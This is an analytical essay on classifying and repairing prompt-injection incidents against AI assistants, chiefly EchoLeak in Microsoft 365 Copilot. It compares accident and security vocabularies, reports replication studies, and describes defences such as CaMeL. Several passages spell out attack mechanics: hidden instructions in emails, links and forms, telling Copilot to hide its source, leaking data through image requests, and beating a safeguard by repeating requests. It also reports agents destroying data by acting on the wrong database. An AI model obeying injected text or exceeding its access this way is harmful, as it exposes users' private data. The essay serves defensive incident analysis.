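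Wang and colleagues also looked for causes within individual runs. They took 208 harmful runs, stopped each one just before the harmful step, and let the same model choose that step again five times. They then made one edit to what the model had read and repeated the five tries. They counted the edited factor as a cause if the edit at least halved the rate of harm, a neutral note did not, and the statistical intervals around the rates with and without the edit did not overlap. With only five tries each, the intervals can avoid overlapping only if the model causes harm every time without the edit and never with it, so the test probably misses weaker causes.

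Removing an attacker's text passed this test in 13 runs, and removing text by a third party who was not an attacker passed it in 21. As in the hypothetical case of the auditor's email, text could be a cause without bad intent. The most common causes were that the user asked for the harmful step in the task (63 runs) and that the agent never saw the hazard (53). Sixty-two runs had more than one cause. The counts do not show how common each kind of cause is in practice, since these 208 runs were only some of the harmful ones.

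### Keeping the text and changing the safeguards

About half of the replications also had runs that kept the hazard, including any injected text, but added safeguards, such as limiting what the agent could access or requiring the user's approval. In the two-by-two table, adding safeguards moves the system from the cell with the leak to the cell on its left.

For some defences, the researchers also wrote an adaptive variant, which changes the attack or hazard to get around the defence. The table combines the results for all five models and includes incidents without an attacker as well as injections.

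| Defence | Harmful runs | Harmful runs with the adaptive variant |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Checks on tools, such as lists of permitted actions | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |
| Data-flow tracking | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |

Adding a defence could prevent harm as completely as removing the hazard. In one replication, a tool's author changed the tool's description after the user had approved the tool. Harm occurred in 15 of 16 runs when the approval applied only to the tool's name, but in none of 16 when the software checked at each call that the description was still the approved one, even though the author had made the same change. By the but-for test, the weak approval system was a cause of the harm.

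Checks on tools did badly against adaptive variants because many checks recognised only one form of an action. In one replication, a check scanned outgoing messages for account balances. The adaptive variant asked for the balances in an attached spreadsheet, which the check did not examine. Removing a named flaw may therefore leave most of the underlying weakness in place.

Data-flow tracking held up much better, though 62 runs is a small sample and the variants did not come from a persistent attacker. The result for confirmation is less certain because the simulated user approved only actions that the task required, whereas a busy employee might approve almost anything. GPT-5.6-luna also completed only 7 of 27 tasks with confirmation, compared with 18 of 27 with data-flow tracking and 94 of 234 without a defence. The other four models completed a larger share of tasks with confirmation than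 without a defence, but the groups contained different tasks.

### Incidents without an attacker

Wang and colleagues confirmed 244 of the 253 reports and kept the 199 in which an action the agent chose had caused the harm and which they could replicate without training a model. Of these, 89 were attacks that researchers had demonstrated on real products, as Aim did with EchoLeak, and 76 of the 89 were prompt injections. Another 72 caused harm in the real world, and of these, 62 had no attacker and only 2 were prompt injections. The most common harm was loss of data, often because an agent acted on the wrong database, file or account.

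The catalogue probably undercounts successful data theft. A company soon notices that its database is gone, but may never notice that an assistant has sent someone a copy of a file. Attackers also have no reason to publish what they did, whereas researchers usually publish the flaws they find. Still, the 62 cases show that an agent with too much access can do serious harm even when nobody is trying to exploit it.

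A well-placed warning prevented much of this kind of harm. The researchers took replications that a model had repeatedly failed, most of which involved no attacker, and added a note after each tool's output that named the hazard and its consequence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then caused harm in 1 of 40 runs. When the note stated the fact but not the consequence, it caused harm in 58% of runs. With a neutral note of the same length, all five models caused harm in 83% to 98% of runs.

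The catalogue's most common root cause is "untrusted instruction", with 82 of the 199 incidents. That count partly reflects the researchers' rule of recording the cause closest to the agent's decision when a report named several. They used "unchecked authority" only when no other label applied. That label means the agent took a high-impact action without the confirmation or limits a human process would require. A prompt injection that succeeded because an agent had far too much access would therefore count as an untrusted instruction, even if either tightening access or removing the injected text would have prevented the harm.

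## Other ways to describe the same incident

Security engineers have their own terms for the parts of an attack, and safety researchers have proposed replacements for Reason's model. An analyst could use any of these vocabularies to describe EchoLeak, in which an outsider's email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak private data. Each vocabulary has categories for only some of the facts.

### Threat, vulnerability, exploit and attack

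In security, a threat is anyone or anything that could cause harm, such as a criminal who wants a company's files. A vulnerability is a weakness that the threat could use, and an exploit is the technique or text that uses it. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) follows the international standard ISO/IEC 27000, which defines an attack as an attempt to destroy, expose, alter, disable or steal an asset, or to access or use it without authorisation.

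In EchoLeak, the threat was an outsider who wanted the company's data, the exploit was the wording of the email, and the attack was sending that email. The vulnerability is listed in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue of known flaws.

"Attack" describes the attacker's input better than "active failure" does, because it does not imply that the attacker made an error. An input is also an attack even if a filter blocks it, whereas an active failure must have an adverse effect. But an attack must be intentional, so a company that recorded only attacks would miss leaks that happen in the same way by accident, as in the hypothetical case of the auditor whose innocent email made an assistant send draft accounts too early.

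The word "threat" prompts analysts to consider who might attack and how. Pustozerova and colleagues cite studies in which attackers overwhelmingly preferred phishing, stolen passwords and compromised suppliers to sophisticated attacks on AI models, because those methods are cheaper and more reliable. That finding is less reassuring about prompt injection than about other attacks on models, since an email like Aim's costs almost nothing to send once somebody has worked out the wording.

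"Latent condition" is a wider term than "vulnerability". The gap in Copilot's link filter was both. If Microsoft's managers set a release date that left too little time to test the filter, that decision was also a latent condition, but not a vulnerability, because an attacker cannot exploit a release date and nobody would give it a CVE number. A company can patch a vulnerability without changing the working practices that produced it.

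The Teams service that forwarded the data is a borderline case, because it was dangerous only in combination with Copilot's security policy. Pustozerova and colleagues describe this problem in AI agents, where every component may work as expected while the system as a whole is vulnerable.

Kamoun and Nicho (2014), in *Human and organizational factors of healthcare data breaches*, reviewed the literature and databases of reported breaches, then used Reason's Swiss cheese model to explain the technical, organisational and human factors behind them. In a later chapter, *A New Perspective on the Swiss Cheese Model*, they argue that the model reveals latent conditions that earlier studies often overlooked. This is a good reason to use "latent condition" alongside "vulnerability", although noticing more conditions does not guarantee fewer breaches.

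### Which control was inadequate

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed a different model in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004). The model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a matter of control. Accidents happen when a system's controls do not adequately handle outside disturbances, component failures or harmful interactions between components.

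A controller in STAMP is a person, program or organisation that enforces safety constraints, which are limits on the system's behaviour. It does this through control actions, which are commands or restrictions that change what the system does, and it receives feedback about the system's state. A thermostat's control action is to switch the heating on or off, and its feedback is the room's temperature. Managers control developers through requirements and reviews, and get feedback from test results and incident reports.

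Leveson illustrates the model with an accident at a chemical reactor in England. The programmers had been told that if a fault occurred, the computer should sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were. A sensor signaled low oil in a gearbox just after catalyst had entered the reactor, when the computer had only started to increase the flow of cooling water. As programmed, the computer kept the flow low. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the atmosphere, although every component had worked as specified.

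Much the same happened with EchoLeak's image request. Company data must not leave without permission, and the browser enforced this constraint by allowing or blocking requests. But the browser had information only about the first domain it contacted, not about where the Teams service would send the request next. An analyst using STAMP would also ask about feedback within Microsoft, such as whether the 2023 report of image leaks in Bing Chat reached the people responsible for Copilot's list of approved domains. An analyst using Reason's picture of slices and holes would be less likely to ask this. The public record does not contain the answer.

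Leveson also developed a method for finding such problems in advance, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and map who or what controls each part of the system. They then look for cases where giving a control action, omitting it, mistiming it, or applying it for too long or too short a time would be unsafe. Finally, they work out how each case could happen.

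Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, extended the method to security and called the result STPA-Sec. The main change is that analysts also consider deliberate acts as possible causes in the final step. They wanted analysts to focus less on the threat and more on the system structure that let it succeed. Leveson returned to the idea in *Safety and Security Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2020), which calls for a broader aim than keeping intruders out.

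Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, apply STPA to a leak that involves no attacker. A user's new calendar appointment, for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, clashes with a work meeting. An AI agent moves the meeting and discloses the appointment in its email to the user's colleagues.

The researchers begin with what each person values. The user values privacy, so disclosing private information is a loss, and the colleagues value prompt notice, so a delay is a loss. From the first loss, the researchers derive a rule that no email may include information that should be kept private from its recipient. The same rule would apply if an attacker had hidden text in a meeting invitation to make the agent disclose the appointment.

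Doshi and colleagues tested their rules on a formal model of the agent, using software that checks every possible sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The software quickly found leaks without the rules and none with them. This is a strong result for the model, but a real product would also need reliable labels for private data. Doshi and colleagues expect the approach to suit agents with one narrow task, because precise safety requirements are hard to state for a general-purpose agent. Copilot, which answers questions about almost any subject at work, is much closer to a general-purpose agent.

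Treating accidents and attacks alike helps analysts decide what must never happen, since the user's appointment should stay private whether an accident or an attack would expose it. But it also makes it harder to judge whether a control is adequate, because a filter that catches nearly all accidental leaks may be useless against an attacker who keeps searching for the cases it misses. Analysts using STPA-Sec can account for such an attacker, but only if they know enough about attacks to imagine one.

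### System factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors

Ezell and colleagues designed their framework specifically for AI agents. It has three categories:

- **System factors** stay the same from one use to the next. They include training data, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions and the scaffolding, which is the ordinary software around the model.
- **Contextual factors** belong to a particular task or setting, such as an unclear request, a faulty tool or a web page that contains injected text.
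- **Cognitive errors** are flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. They come closest to the harm, but they arise from the other two kinds of factor.

Investigators can classify injected text as a contextual factor without deciding whether its author made an error or broke a rule. "Cognitive error" is also easier to apply to a model than Reason's definition of error, which depends on a plan and an intended outcome. Ezell and colleagues use the term for observable flaws in an agent's behaviour and do not assume that the agent has a human-like mind. It gives investigators a place to record what the model did, which they lack in the security vocabulary.

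But the contextual category is too broad. Ezell and colleagues include in it the presence of sensitive data and excessive access to tools, and they give EchoLeak as an example of the latter. Microsoft's decision to let Copilot search strangers' emails alongside private files could therefore fall into the same category as the attacker's email. Reason's terms separate the standing design decision from the outsider's act.

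Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between system and context can be unclear, and advise analysts to use whichever category best helps them find a remedy. This advice is sensible for a single investigation, but it would make statistics from many investigations hard to compare.

The framework also has no category for management. Ezell and colleagues were inspired by methods that trace accidents to organisational practices, but their system factors are all technical.

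The table applies the four vocabularies to five facts about EchoLeak. Some of the classifications are debatable.

| Fact | Reason | Security terms | STAMP | Ezell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider sent an email containing instructions | Part of the local trigger | Attack | Outside disturbance | Contextual factor |
| The model followed the instructions | Active failure, by analogy | No separate term | Unsafe control action | Cognitive error |
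| The link filter missed some notations | Latent condition | Vulnerability | Inadequate control | System factor |
| Copilot combined outside email with private files | Latent condition | Vulnerability, or just a design choice | Missing constraint | Contextual factor |
| Microsoft closed a related report as low severity | Possible latent condition | No term | Possibly inadequate response to feedback | No category |

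The vocabularies differ most in how they treat the closed report. Reason's model and STAMP both have a category for management decisions, where the report fits, though neither strengthens the evidence that the report contributed to EchoLeak. The category is still useful because an investigator who has to leave it blank will at least know that something is missing.

### Criticisms of Reason's model

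Leveson proposed STAMP partly because she was dissatisfied with models that explain accidents as chains of events. One of her examples is the 1995 crash of an American Airlines flight near Cali, Colombia. The pilot asked to approach by way of a radio beacon called Rozo, then typed "R" into the flight computer. This selected a different beacon, and the aircraft turned towards mountains.

Leveson lists seven plausible explanations for the link between the request and the typing, from the pilot's failure to check the new course to the lack of a worldwide standard for navigation databases. If an investigator picks only one, the choice may depend more on the investigator than on the crash.

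In later work, Leveson described the Swiss cheese model as a new version of H. W. Heinrich's domino model from the 1930s, in which each domino knocks over the next. Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, replies that this confuses sufficient causes with necessary ones. The first domino's fall is sufficient to bring down the rest if nothing else changes. In Reason's model, one barrier's failure does not cause the next, and an accident needs all the failures together. Hopkins is right, as EchoLeak shows, because getting past the classifier did nothing to weaken the link filter.

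Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) make a stronger criticism in *Unsafe at any AUC*. They write that the Swiss cheese model assumes failures are random, and that accidents can occur even when no component has failed. Reason's change from "latent failure" to "latent condition" addresses the second point. Larouzee and Le Coze attribute this change to advice from John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer.

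The point about randomness is harder to answer when somebody is deliberately looking for the holes. Hopkins accepts that barriers often depend on one another but says this is not a flaw in the model. Hopkins thinks major accidents usually happen because barriers that should have been in place were not, rather than because of an extremely improbable coincidence. This is a good defence of using the model to explain a past leak, but it does not help estimate the chance of the next one.

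The two models differ less than the dispute suggests. Hopkins considers Leveson's approach very similar to Reason's. Larouzee and Le Coze describe a 1995 version of Reason's diagram that presents an accident as a loss of control over risks and uses double-headed arrows to show feedback, though Reason soon abandoned it. They also suggest that some critics had academic reputations to build or consulting services to sell. The same could be said of Reason, who co-directed a consultancy, but these motives don't determine which side is right.

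Other critics find the model too vague because the picture gives investigators no method for matching its slices and holes to facts about a real case. Reason conceded that standard scientific methods could not refute the model, but said he had never intended it to be scientific in that sense. Larouzee and Le Coze argue that its looseness is useful because people with different expertise can discuss an accident using the same picture.

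EchoLeak supports the critics on this point. One analyst could call the attacker's email a hazard and another could call it an active failure, and the Swiss cheese diagram would not show which was right. They would have to go back to Reason's definitions, which are not entirely consistent.

Another criticism is that the search for latent conditions has no natural end. Reason himself worried in 1997 that "the pendulum may have swung too far" towards causes remote from the accident. Larouzee and Le Coze also quote a 2004 paper by Young and colleagues, who warned that investigations could become "a desperate witch-hunt for the latent offenders" when the main cause might have been ordinary human error.

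Every accident has an infinite number of but-for causes. An injured worker would have been safe if he had stayed at home, for example, but knowing this is of little practical use. Hopkins therefore concentrates on causes that somebody can control.

By this rule, an investigator of EchoLeak can ignore the invention of email but not the list of approved domains. The rule is less clear about the lack of an enforced boundary between instructions and data. Microsoft could not add such a boundary to a language model, but it could decide what the model was allowed to read. The investigator should therefore ask who could have made a different decision, as well as who could have removed the weakness. There is too little public evidence about EchoLeak to trace its causes back to ones too remote to matter.

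### What an incident report should record

Investigators can use these categories only if someone has kept the evidence. In September 2026, Pustozerova and colleagues proposed what reports on attacks against AI agents should contain, drawing on the views of 23 experts from universities and industry.

They distinguish security reports from safety reports, which usually start with a harm caused by a malfunction. Safety work is meant to protect people from the AI system, and security work is meant to protect the system from malicious outsiders. Security reporting starts from the assumption that an attacker exploited a vulnerability and that the system's operator was the victim, so they conclude that a security report needs more information about the attacker. EchoLeak belongs to both fields, because an attack on Copilot would have harmed the people whose data it leaked.

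The table summarises their proposals. The last column applies them to a leak like EchoLeak.

| Subject | What to record | What it could establish |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's activity | Messages, reasoning, and all data read or changed, with its source | Which email contained the instructions and when the agent read it |
| Autonomy | What the design allowed the agent to do alone, and what it actually did alone | Whether anyone approved the transfer |
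| Tools | The tools available, the tools used, and their inputs and responses | How the data left |
| Authority | The agent's identity and login tokens, the limits of trust, and who delegated the task | Whose permissions the agent used |
| Other agents | The planned and actual arrangement of agents, and the messages between them | Whether injected text spread from one agent to another |

Pustozerova and colleagues place more emphasis than Ezell and colleagues on changes to an agent's memory, which could reveal tampering, and on trust and delegation, which could help trace a breach to its origin. Ezell and colleagues are more helpful on latent conditions, because the change history they ask for could show when Copilot's link filter first missed a notation. They would include redacted logs and the exact system version in the report, and give investigators fuller records on request.

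Pustozerova and colleagues' proposal stresses the attacker, but their list includes little information about one. The closest item is the source of the injected text. The list has no entry for what the attacker knew about the system or for earlier failed attempts, which could show whether someone had been adapting the attack. Some of this information may belong elsewhere in a report, since the proposal is to expand existing reporting schemes, not replace them. Like Ezell and colleagues' list, this one also leaves out management decisions.

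An attacker can also interfere with the evidence. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that attackers may alter logs or design an attack so that it does not show up in reports. They may also attack a company because the report it must file could expose confidential information. If AI agents write or analyse the reports, injected text could target them too. Aim's email did something similar on a small scale, with an instruction to Copilot not to cite the email as a source. Accident investigators also deal with missing records, but a natural cause such as the tide at Zeebrugge does not deliberately conceal evidence. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore recommend tamper-resistant storage and want companies to separate the evidence they keep from what they disclose.

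Companies can also lose evidence by deleting logs too soon. The European Union's AI Act requires certain logs to be kept for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues say this may be too short for an attack that develops gradually. If an attacker planted a document in January and an AI assistant retrieved it in June, a company that discovered the leak in August might already have deleted the record of who planted the document.

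The Act's duty to report serious incidents is also limited because it depends on harm, not on whether an attacker has compromised the system. A vulnerability like EchoLeak therefore falls outside it unless the required harm occurs. Pustozerova and colleagues point to European aviation as a better precedent. Its rules combine compulsory and voluntary reporting, remove identifying details and protect people from punishment for reporting.

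## What each description leads people to repair

People who describe EchoLeak as a malicious email that got past a filter will probably try to improve the filter, while those who describe it as a product that let strangers' text control private files will look for a way to keep that text and those files apart. Both repairs address a real cause, but one would stop more future attacks than the other.

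### Types, tokens and tokenism

Reason's 1990 paper distinguishes types, which are general kinds of failure, from tokens, which are particular instances. Reason credits Patrick Hudson of the University of Leiden with first applying this distinction to accidents. Deficient training is a type, and the overwork, time pressure and ignorance of hazards it can produce are its tokens. Better training could prevent all of these, as well as tokens nobody has noticed yet.

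Reason used "tokenism" to mean concentrating on preventing specific unsafe acts from recurring. He thought it futile because the next unsafe act will probably be a different one. He made an exception for acts in a recognisable category, such as failing to wear safety equipment, which a targeted programme can reduce. He also accepted that some unsafe acts would happen whatever anyone did, so a system would still need defences to limit their consequences.

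In prompt injection, blocking one injected wording is a token repair, while removing a route by which untrusted text can cause private data to be sent out is a type repair. Reason's objection to tokenism is stronger here, because an attacker will deliberately avoid a blocked wording. But attackers can also send the same text to many targets, so blocking it may protect thousands of mailboxes until somebody rewrites it. Token repairs rarely have this benefit after an accident.

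Reason called the distinction hierarchical, meaning that the same repair can count as either kind depending on what it is compared with. If Microsoft added a missing link notation to Copilot's filter, that would be a type repair compared with blocking Aim's email, because it would stop every email that relied on the notation. But it would be a token repair compared with preventing Copilot's answers from contacting outside servers at all. Asking what an attacker would have to change to succeed again is more useful than asking which kind a repair is.

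### From blocking words to closing routes

A flaw in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building custom AI agents, led to a repair near the token end. *A Copilot Studio Story 2* (Sharbat, 2025) describes tests by the security company Zenity on its replica of a customer-service agent that the consultancy McKinsey had built. Anyone could trigger the replica by emailing it. One email made it send back a file of account managers and their customers, and another made it send records from a connected Salesforce database.

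Zenity reported the flaw on 21 February 2025, and Microsoft issued a fix on 24 April, after which the original emails stopped working. Microsoft did not explain the fix, but Zenity's tests suggested that it was mainly a classifier that recognised the malicious text. Sharbat compared this to adding one malware sample to a list of blocked files. The comparison may be a little unfair, since a classifier usually catches more than one exact text, but, as Sharbat warned, other wordings would still work. Sharbat advised customers to specify which addresses could trigger an agent. An attacker would then need to send from an approved address, which is considerably harder.

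Training a model to resist injected text can also protect against wordings nobody has seen before. Unlike closing routes one at a time, it does not require developers to know how the data would leave. But it still depends on the model's judgment, as do the tags Reddy and Gujral propose putting around outside text. Their proposal to keep outside email apart from internal documents would create a firmer boundary if ordinary software enforced it. They acknowledge that restricting Copilot's use of outside email could make it miss relevant information, such as a client's reply about a project.

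Permission limits work whatever the model outputs. An assistant that cannot open payroll files cannot leak them, although an attacker can still take anything else the assistant can open. Companies cannot restrict access very far without making the assistant useless. A finance manager's assistant, for example, needs the accounts.

For user confirmation to work, the software has to request approval for the right actions, and the user has to understand each request. *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) describes an agent that could email its own user without the user's approval. Such emails can leak data even though they go only to someone who already has access to it. They could contain images from outside websites, and opening an email could send an attacker a link for downloading the user's files.

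Data-flow tracking goes further, because it restricts where private data can go even when the model has followed the attacker's instructions. Pustozerova and colleagues report that security researchers similarly want developers to treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce security rules in the system around it.

### How CaMeL tracks data

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a defence of this kind called CaMeL. It uses two language models and an interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs a program one step at a time. Suppose an employee asks an assistant to send the minutes of Monday's meeting to the address in a consultant's latest email.

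1. A "privileged" model reads the employee's request and a list of tools, but not the email or the minutes. It writes a short program that finds the email, extracts an address, finds the minutes and sends them.
2. The interpreter runs the program. To extract the address, it passes the email to a "quarantined" model, which has no tools and can only return information in the requested format.
3. The interpreter keeps a record of where each piece of data came from and who may read it. Anything derived from that data carries the same restrictions.
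4. Before sending the minutes, the interpreter checks this record against a policy that someone wrote in advance. The policy might allow minutes to go only to people who already have access to them. If the address belongs to someone else, the interpreter blocks the message or asks the employee.

Suppose the consultant's email contains injected text asking for the payroll file. The quarantined model may follow the instruction, but it cannot open the file, and the program has no step that opens it. A cleverer attacker would make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of the consultant's. Using two models would not prevent this, because the program would still be carrying out the steps the employee asked for. The policy check would block it, since the attacker has no right to read the minutes.

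Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks such as managing email and making bank transfers. The assistant completed 77% of tasks with CaMeL, compared with 84% for an undefended system. This is a modest drop for tasks that a model can plan in advance. An open-ended request such as "do what my manager's email asks" is harder, because the privileged model cannot read the email to plan the work. Somebody also has to write the policies, and employees have to answer any requests for approval.

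Later designs have tried to make this approach more flexible. Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa and colleagues, 2025), lets a model plan as it works while software tracks the data it has read. Once the model has read untrusted text, the software can block risky actions. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner writes every branch of the plan before the agent sees anything an attacker could have altered. Performance fell much further with this design, to at most 57% of that of leading models. Attackers could still steer an agent into the wrong branch by changing what appeared on the screen.

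CaMeL would not automatically have prevented EchoLeak. Copilot could legitimately use private files to answer the employee's question. A quarantined model that followed Aim's email could have put private data into an image address in that answer. A policy that checked only whether the employee was allowed to read the answer would have let Copilot display it, and the browser would then have loaded the image. To stop the leak, the developers would have had to treat loading an image as sending data to whoever runs the server, and to know that the Teams service forwarded requests.

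### Three later flaws in Copilot products

If Microsoft's repairs had removed whole types of weakness, researchers should have found it harder to reuse the same methods. Three flaws disclosed in 2026, Reprompt, ShareLeak and SearchLeak, allow a partial test of this. They affected different products, so similar attacks do not necessarily mean an earlier repair failed.

*Reprompt*, by the data-security company Varonis, describes an attack on Copilot Personal, the consumer version of Copilot. A link to Copilot could include a question in its web address, which Copilot would treat as if the user had typed it. An attacker could put instructions there instead and persuade someone to click the link. Copilot had a safeguard that removed private data from its requests to outside websites, but it covered only the first request, so Varonis got around it by instructing Copilot to do everything twice.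 The attacker's server could then reply with further instructions, and the theft of data could continue after the user closed the chat. Microsoft patched the flaw in January 2026, according to TechRepublic's *How ‘Reprompt’ Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026).

The CVE number usually attached to Reprompt may be wrong. Pustozerova and colleagues pair it with CVE-2026-24307 but cite no source. MITRE's public catalogue entry for that number, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), lists Microsoft 365 Copilot as the affected product, but Varonis wrote that Reprompt did not affect enterprise customers using that product. The pairing could still be right, because the entry's date of 22 January fits and one of Pustozerova's coauthors works at Microsoft's Security Response Center. Microsoft may have used the wrong product name. Until the pairing is confirmed,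 the entry's description and severity score are not good evidence about Reprompt.

ShareLeak affected Copilot Studio. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) reported that researchers at Capsule Security found an attacker could type instructions into a SharePoint form and make an agent send data to the attacker's server. Here the product does match the one in MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the entry for CVE-2026-21520. Microsoft classified the weakness as command injection, a failure to neutralise text that a system may treat as a command. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) lists an official fix and no known exploitation, but does not describe what Microsoft changed.

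SearchLeak affected the Enterprise Search feature of Microsoft 365 Copilot, which searches a company's emails, meetings and files. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes three weaknesses that an attacker had to combine. Enterprise Search followed instructions in a link's address, as Copilot Personal had. A safeguard converted image code in Copilot's answers into harmless text only after the answer was complete, when the browser had already requested the image. The browser's security policy allowed images from Bing, and Bing's image search would fetch an address on the attacker's server. Microsoft's advisory for CVE-2026-42824, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (4 June 2026), describes the flaw as fully mitigated and not exploited, again without details of the repair.

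| Flaw | Product | How the instructions arrived | How the data left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reprompt | Copilot Personal | In a link's address | Copilot's requests to the attacker's server |
| ShareLeak | Copilot Studio | In a SharePoint form | An agent's transfer to the attacker's server |
| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search | In a link's address | An image request forwarded by Bing |

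The clearest recurrence is the use of instructions in a link. Varonis found the method in Copilot Personal and was surprised that it also worked in Enterprise Search, which was supposed to have stronger safeguards. Whatever Microsoft changed after Reprompt apparently did not protect every Copilot product that accepted questions this way. But the two products may not have shared code or developers. Researchers had previously reported the same feature in ChatGPT and Perplexity, so different companies can evidently create this weakness independently.

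SearchLeak's use of Bing also resembles EchoLeak's use of Teams. In both, an approved Microsoft service contacted the attacker's server on the browser's behalf. Microsoft had known about this danger since Aim's report in early 2025. It may not have checked its other approved services, or it may have checked and missed Bing's image search. Varonis points out that this kind of weakness has been familiar in web security for over a decade, so it could easily have arisen twice without a common cause.

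ShareLeak is weaker evidence about repair depth. Like Zenity's earlier attack, it let an outsider's text control an agent in Copilot Studio, but the text came through a form instead of an email. Sharbat expected this sort of attack to remain possible. But nobody has shown that ShareLeak got past the classifier Microsoft had apparently added, or that the classifier examined text from forms.

Reason's 1990 paper includes Ron Westrum's classification of how organisations respond to bad news about safety. Some deny the problem, while others make a local repair, such as modifying one piece of equipment, but deny that the problem is any wider. The best carry out reforms, applying the lesson everywhere or redesigning the whole system. Varonis's two findings look more like the result of local repairs than reform, but Westrum's local repair category also requires the organisation to deny the wider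 problem, which Microsoft did not do. Its stated policy is to look for variants of reported flaws.

Reprompt and SearchLeak also show why anyone proposing a type repair has to specify the type. Separating retrieved emails from private files would not have stopped either attack, because the attacker's text arrived as the user's own request. CaMeL's privileged model would have trusted it for the same reason. Controls on outgoing data would have been more useful, provided they covered every request and took effect before the browser loaded an image.

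### Why investigators need facts about the attacker

If a company discovers that a criminal has used an email to steal its data through Copilot, its staff need to know what the criminal took, whether the theft is continuing and which other employees received the email. They can't learn any of this from an explanation that covers only the product's design.

To find other victims, security teams need details of the particular attack that a designer might dismiss as tokens. After SearchLeak, Varonis advised them to look for Copilot links containing image code or instructions to put data into an image address. The search could miss a new link that an attacker had disguised differently, but it could still find people who had clicked the old one, whereas a design repair would protect them only from future theft.

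Containing the damage requires even more information. SearchLeak could expose security codes and password-reset links, and fixing Copilot does not cancel a reset link that an attacker already has. In Reprompt, the malicious link contained only the opening instructions, and the rest came from the attacker's server. Investigators would have needed a record of the whole exchange, not just the link, to work out what the attacker asked for.

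Design repairs also take time. Microsoft needed about four months to fix EchoLeak after Aim reported it. If criminals had been using the flaw during those months, blocking the wording and servers they used would have been far better than waiting. Reason's criticism of tokenism is about where safety specialists should concentrate their long-term efforts, so a company can accept it and still remove a known malicious email from its employees' mailboxes.

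Other companies may have even more use for facts about the attacker. Microsoft's customers could have done little with a detailed explanation of the gap in Copilot's link filter, but they could have searched for a sender's address or blocked a server. Pustozerova and colleagues cite earlier research showing that incident reports can help identify new malicious actors, and note that court cases may require evidence of a certain standard. Identifying the attacker can also affect the response. If a criminal sent the same email to thousands of companies, a broad warning is needed. A competitor who wanted one company's plans may try phishing next, which no change to Copilot would prevent.

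These are good reasons to study the attacker, but they don't justify calling the attacker's input an active failure. A security team can trace a server without deciding whether the person who rented it made an error in Reason's sense. Facts about attackers can also mislead, because the sender's address may belong to another victim whose account the attacker has taken over. And a team that focuses on finding the culprit may leave the product unchanged.

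### Two lists for EchoLeak

An investigation can address both the attacker and the design by keeping two lists. One contains the attacker's actions, with the evidence and immediate response for each, and the other contains conditions the organisation can change, with possible repairs. The employee's question belongs on neither list, since it was not an attack and needs no repair. Investigators can record it in the timeline, along with when the model followed the email's instructions. The model's tendency to follow such emails goes on the list of conditions.

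The next table shows how Microsoft or a customer might have responded if a criminal had done what Aim did in its tests.

| Attacker's action | Evidence to look for | Immediate response |
|---|---|---|
| Practised on Copilot and changed the attack when it failed | Unusual requests and blocked images in the practice account | Microsoft suspends the account and checks for related ones |
| Sent an email covering many workplace subjects | Sender, time and full text | Remove copies from every mailbox; warn other companies |
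| Addressed the instructions to a person | Similar wording in other emails | Update the classifier and search older mail |
| Told Copilot not to cite the email | Copilot's record of what it retrieved | Check that record, not just the sources the employee saw |
| Collected the data through the Teams service | The destination address and times of requests | Block the destination; preserve the logs |
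| Obtained private information | The content of the requests | Change exposed passwords and tell the people affected |

The list of conditions is mainly for Microsoft. The two kinds of repair in the table are relative to each other. Microsoft reportedly changed how it handles links and outside email, but the other repairs in the table are only possibilities.

| Condition | Narrow repair | Deeper repair |
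|---|---|---|
| The classifier missed instructions addressed to a person | Add Aim's wording to its training examples | Limit what the assistant can do after reading outside text |
| The filter missed some link and image notations | Add the missing notations | Stop answers from loading anything from an address the model wrote |
| An approved Teams service fetched outside addresses | Block that service | Check every approved domain for services that do the same |
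| Outside email and private files entered the model's input together | Block emails resembling Aim's | Keep them apart, or track the private data and restrict where it can go |
| Copilot could leave the email out of its sources | Detect requests not to cite a document | Have ordinary software list everything Copilot retrieved |
| Microsoft had closed a related report as low severity | Reassess that report | Assess how each reported flaw could combine with others |

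The lists overlap in subject because almost every successful action relied on some condition. Aim's instruction not to cite the email worked only because the model controlled the list of sources. Investigators can pair each action with the condition it relied on, and if they can't find one, they may not yet understand why the action worked. A condition the attacker never used may still be dangerous, like the SharePoint service that Aim could have used but did not need.

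The division also depends on who is investigating. A Microsoft customer's list of conditions would be much shorter, and would mostly cover which files employees and their assistants can open. After SearchLeak, eSecurity Planet's *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* advised customers to review those permissions and monitor Copilot for unusual searches. It also advised them to check that Copilot was fully patched, although Microsoft said in its advisory that customers did not need to do anything.

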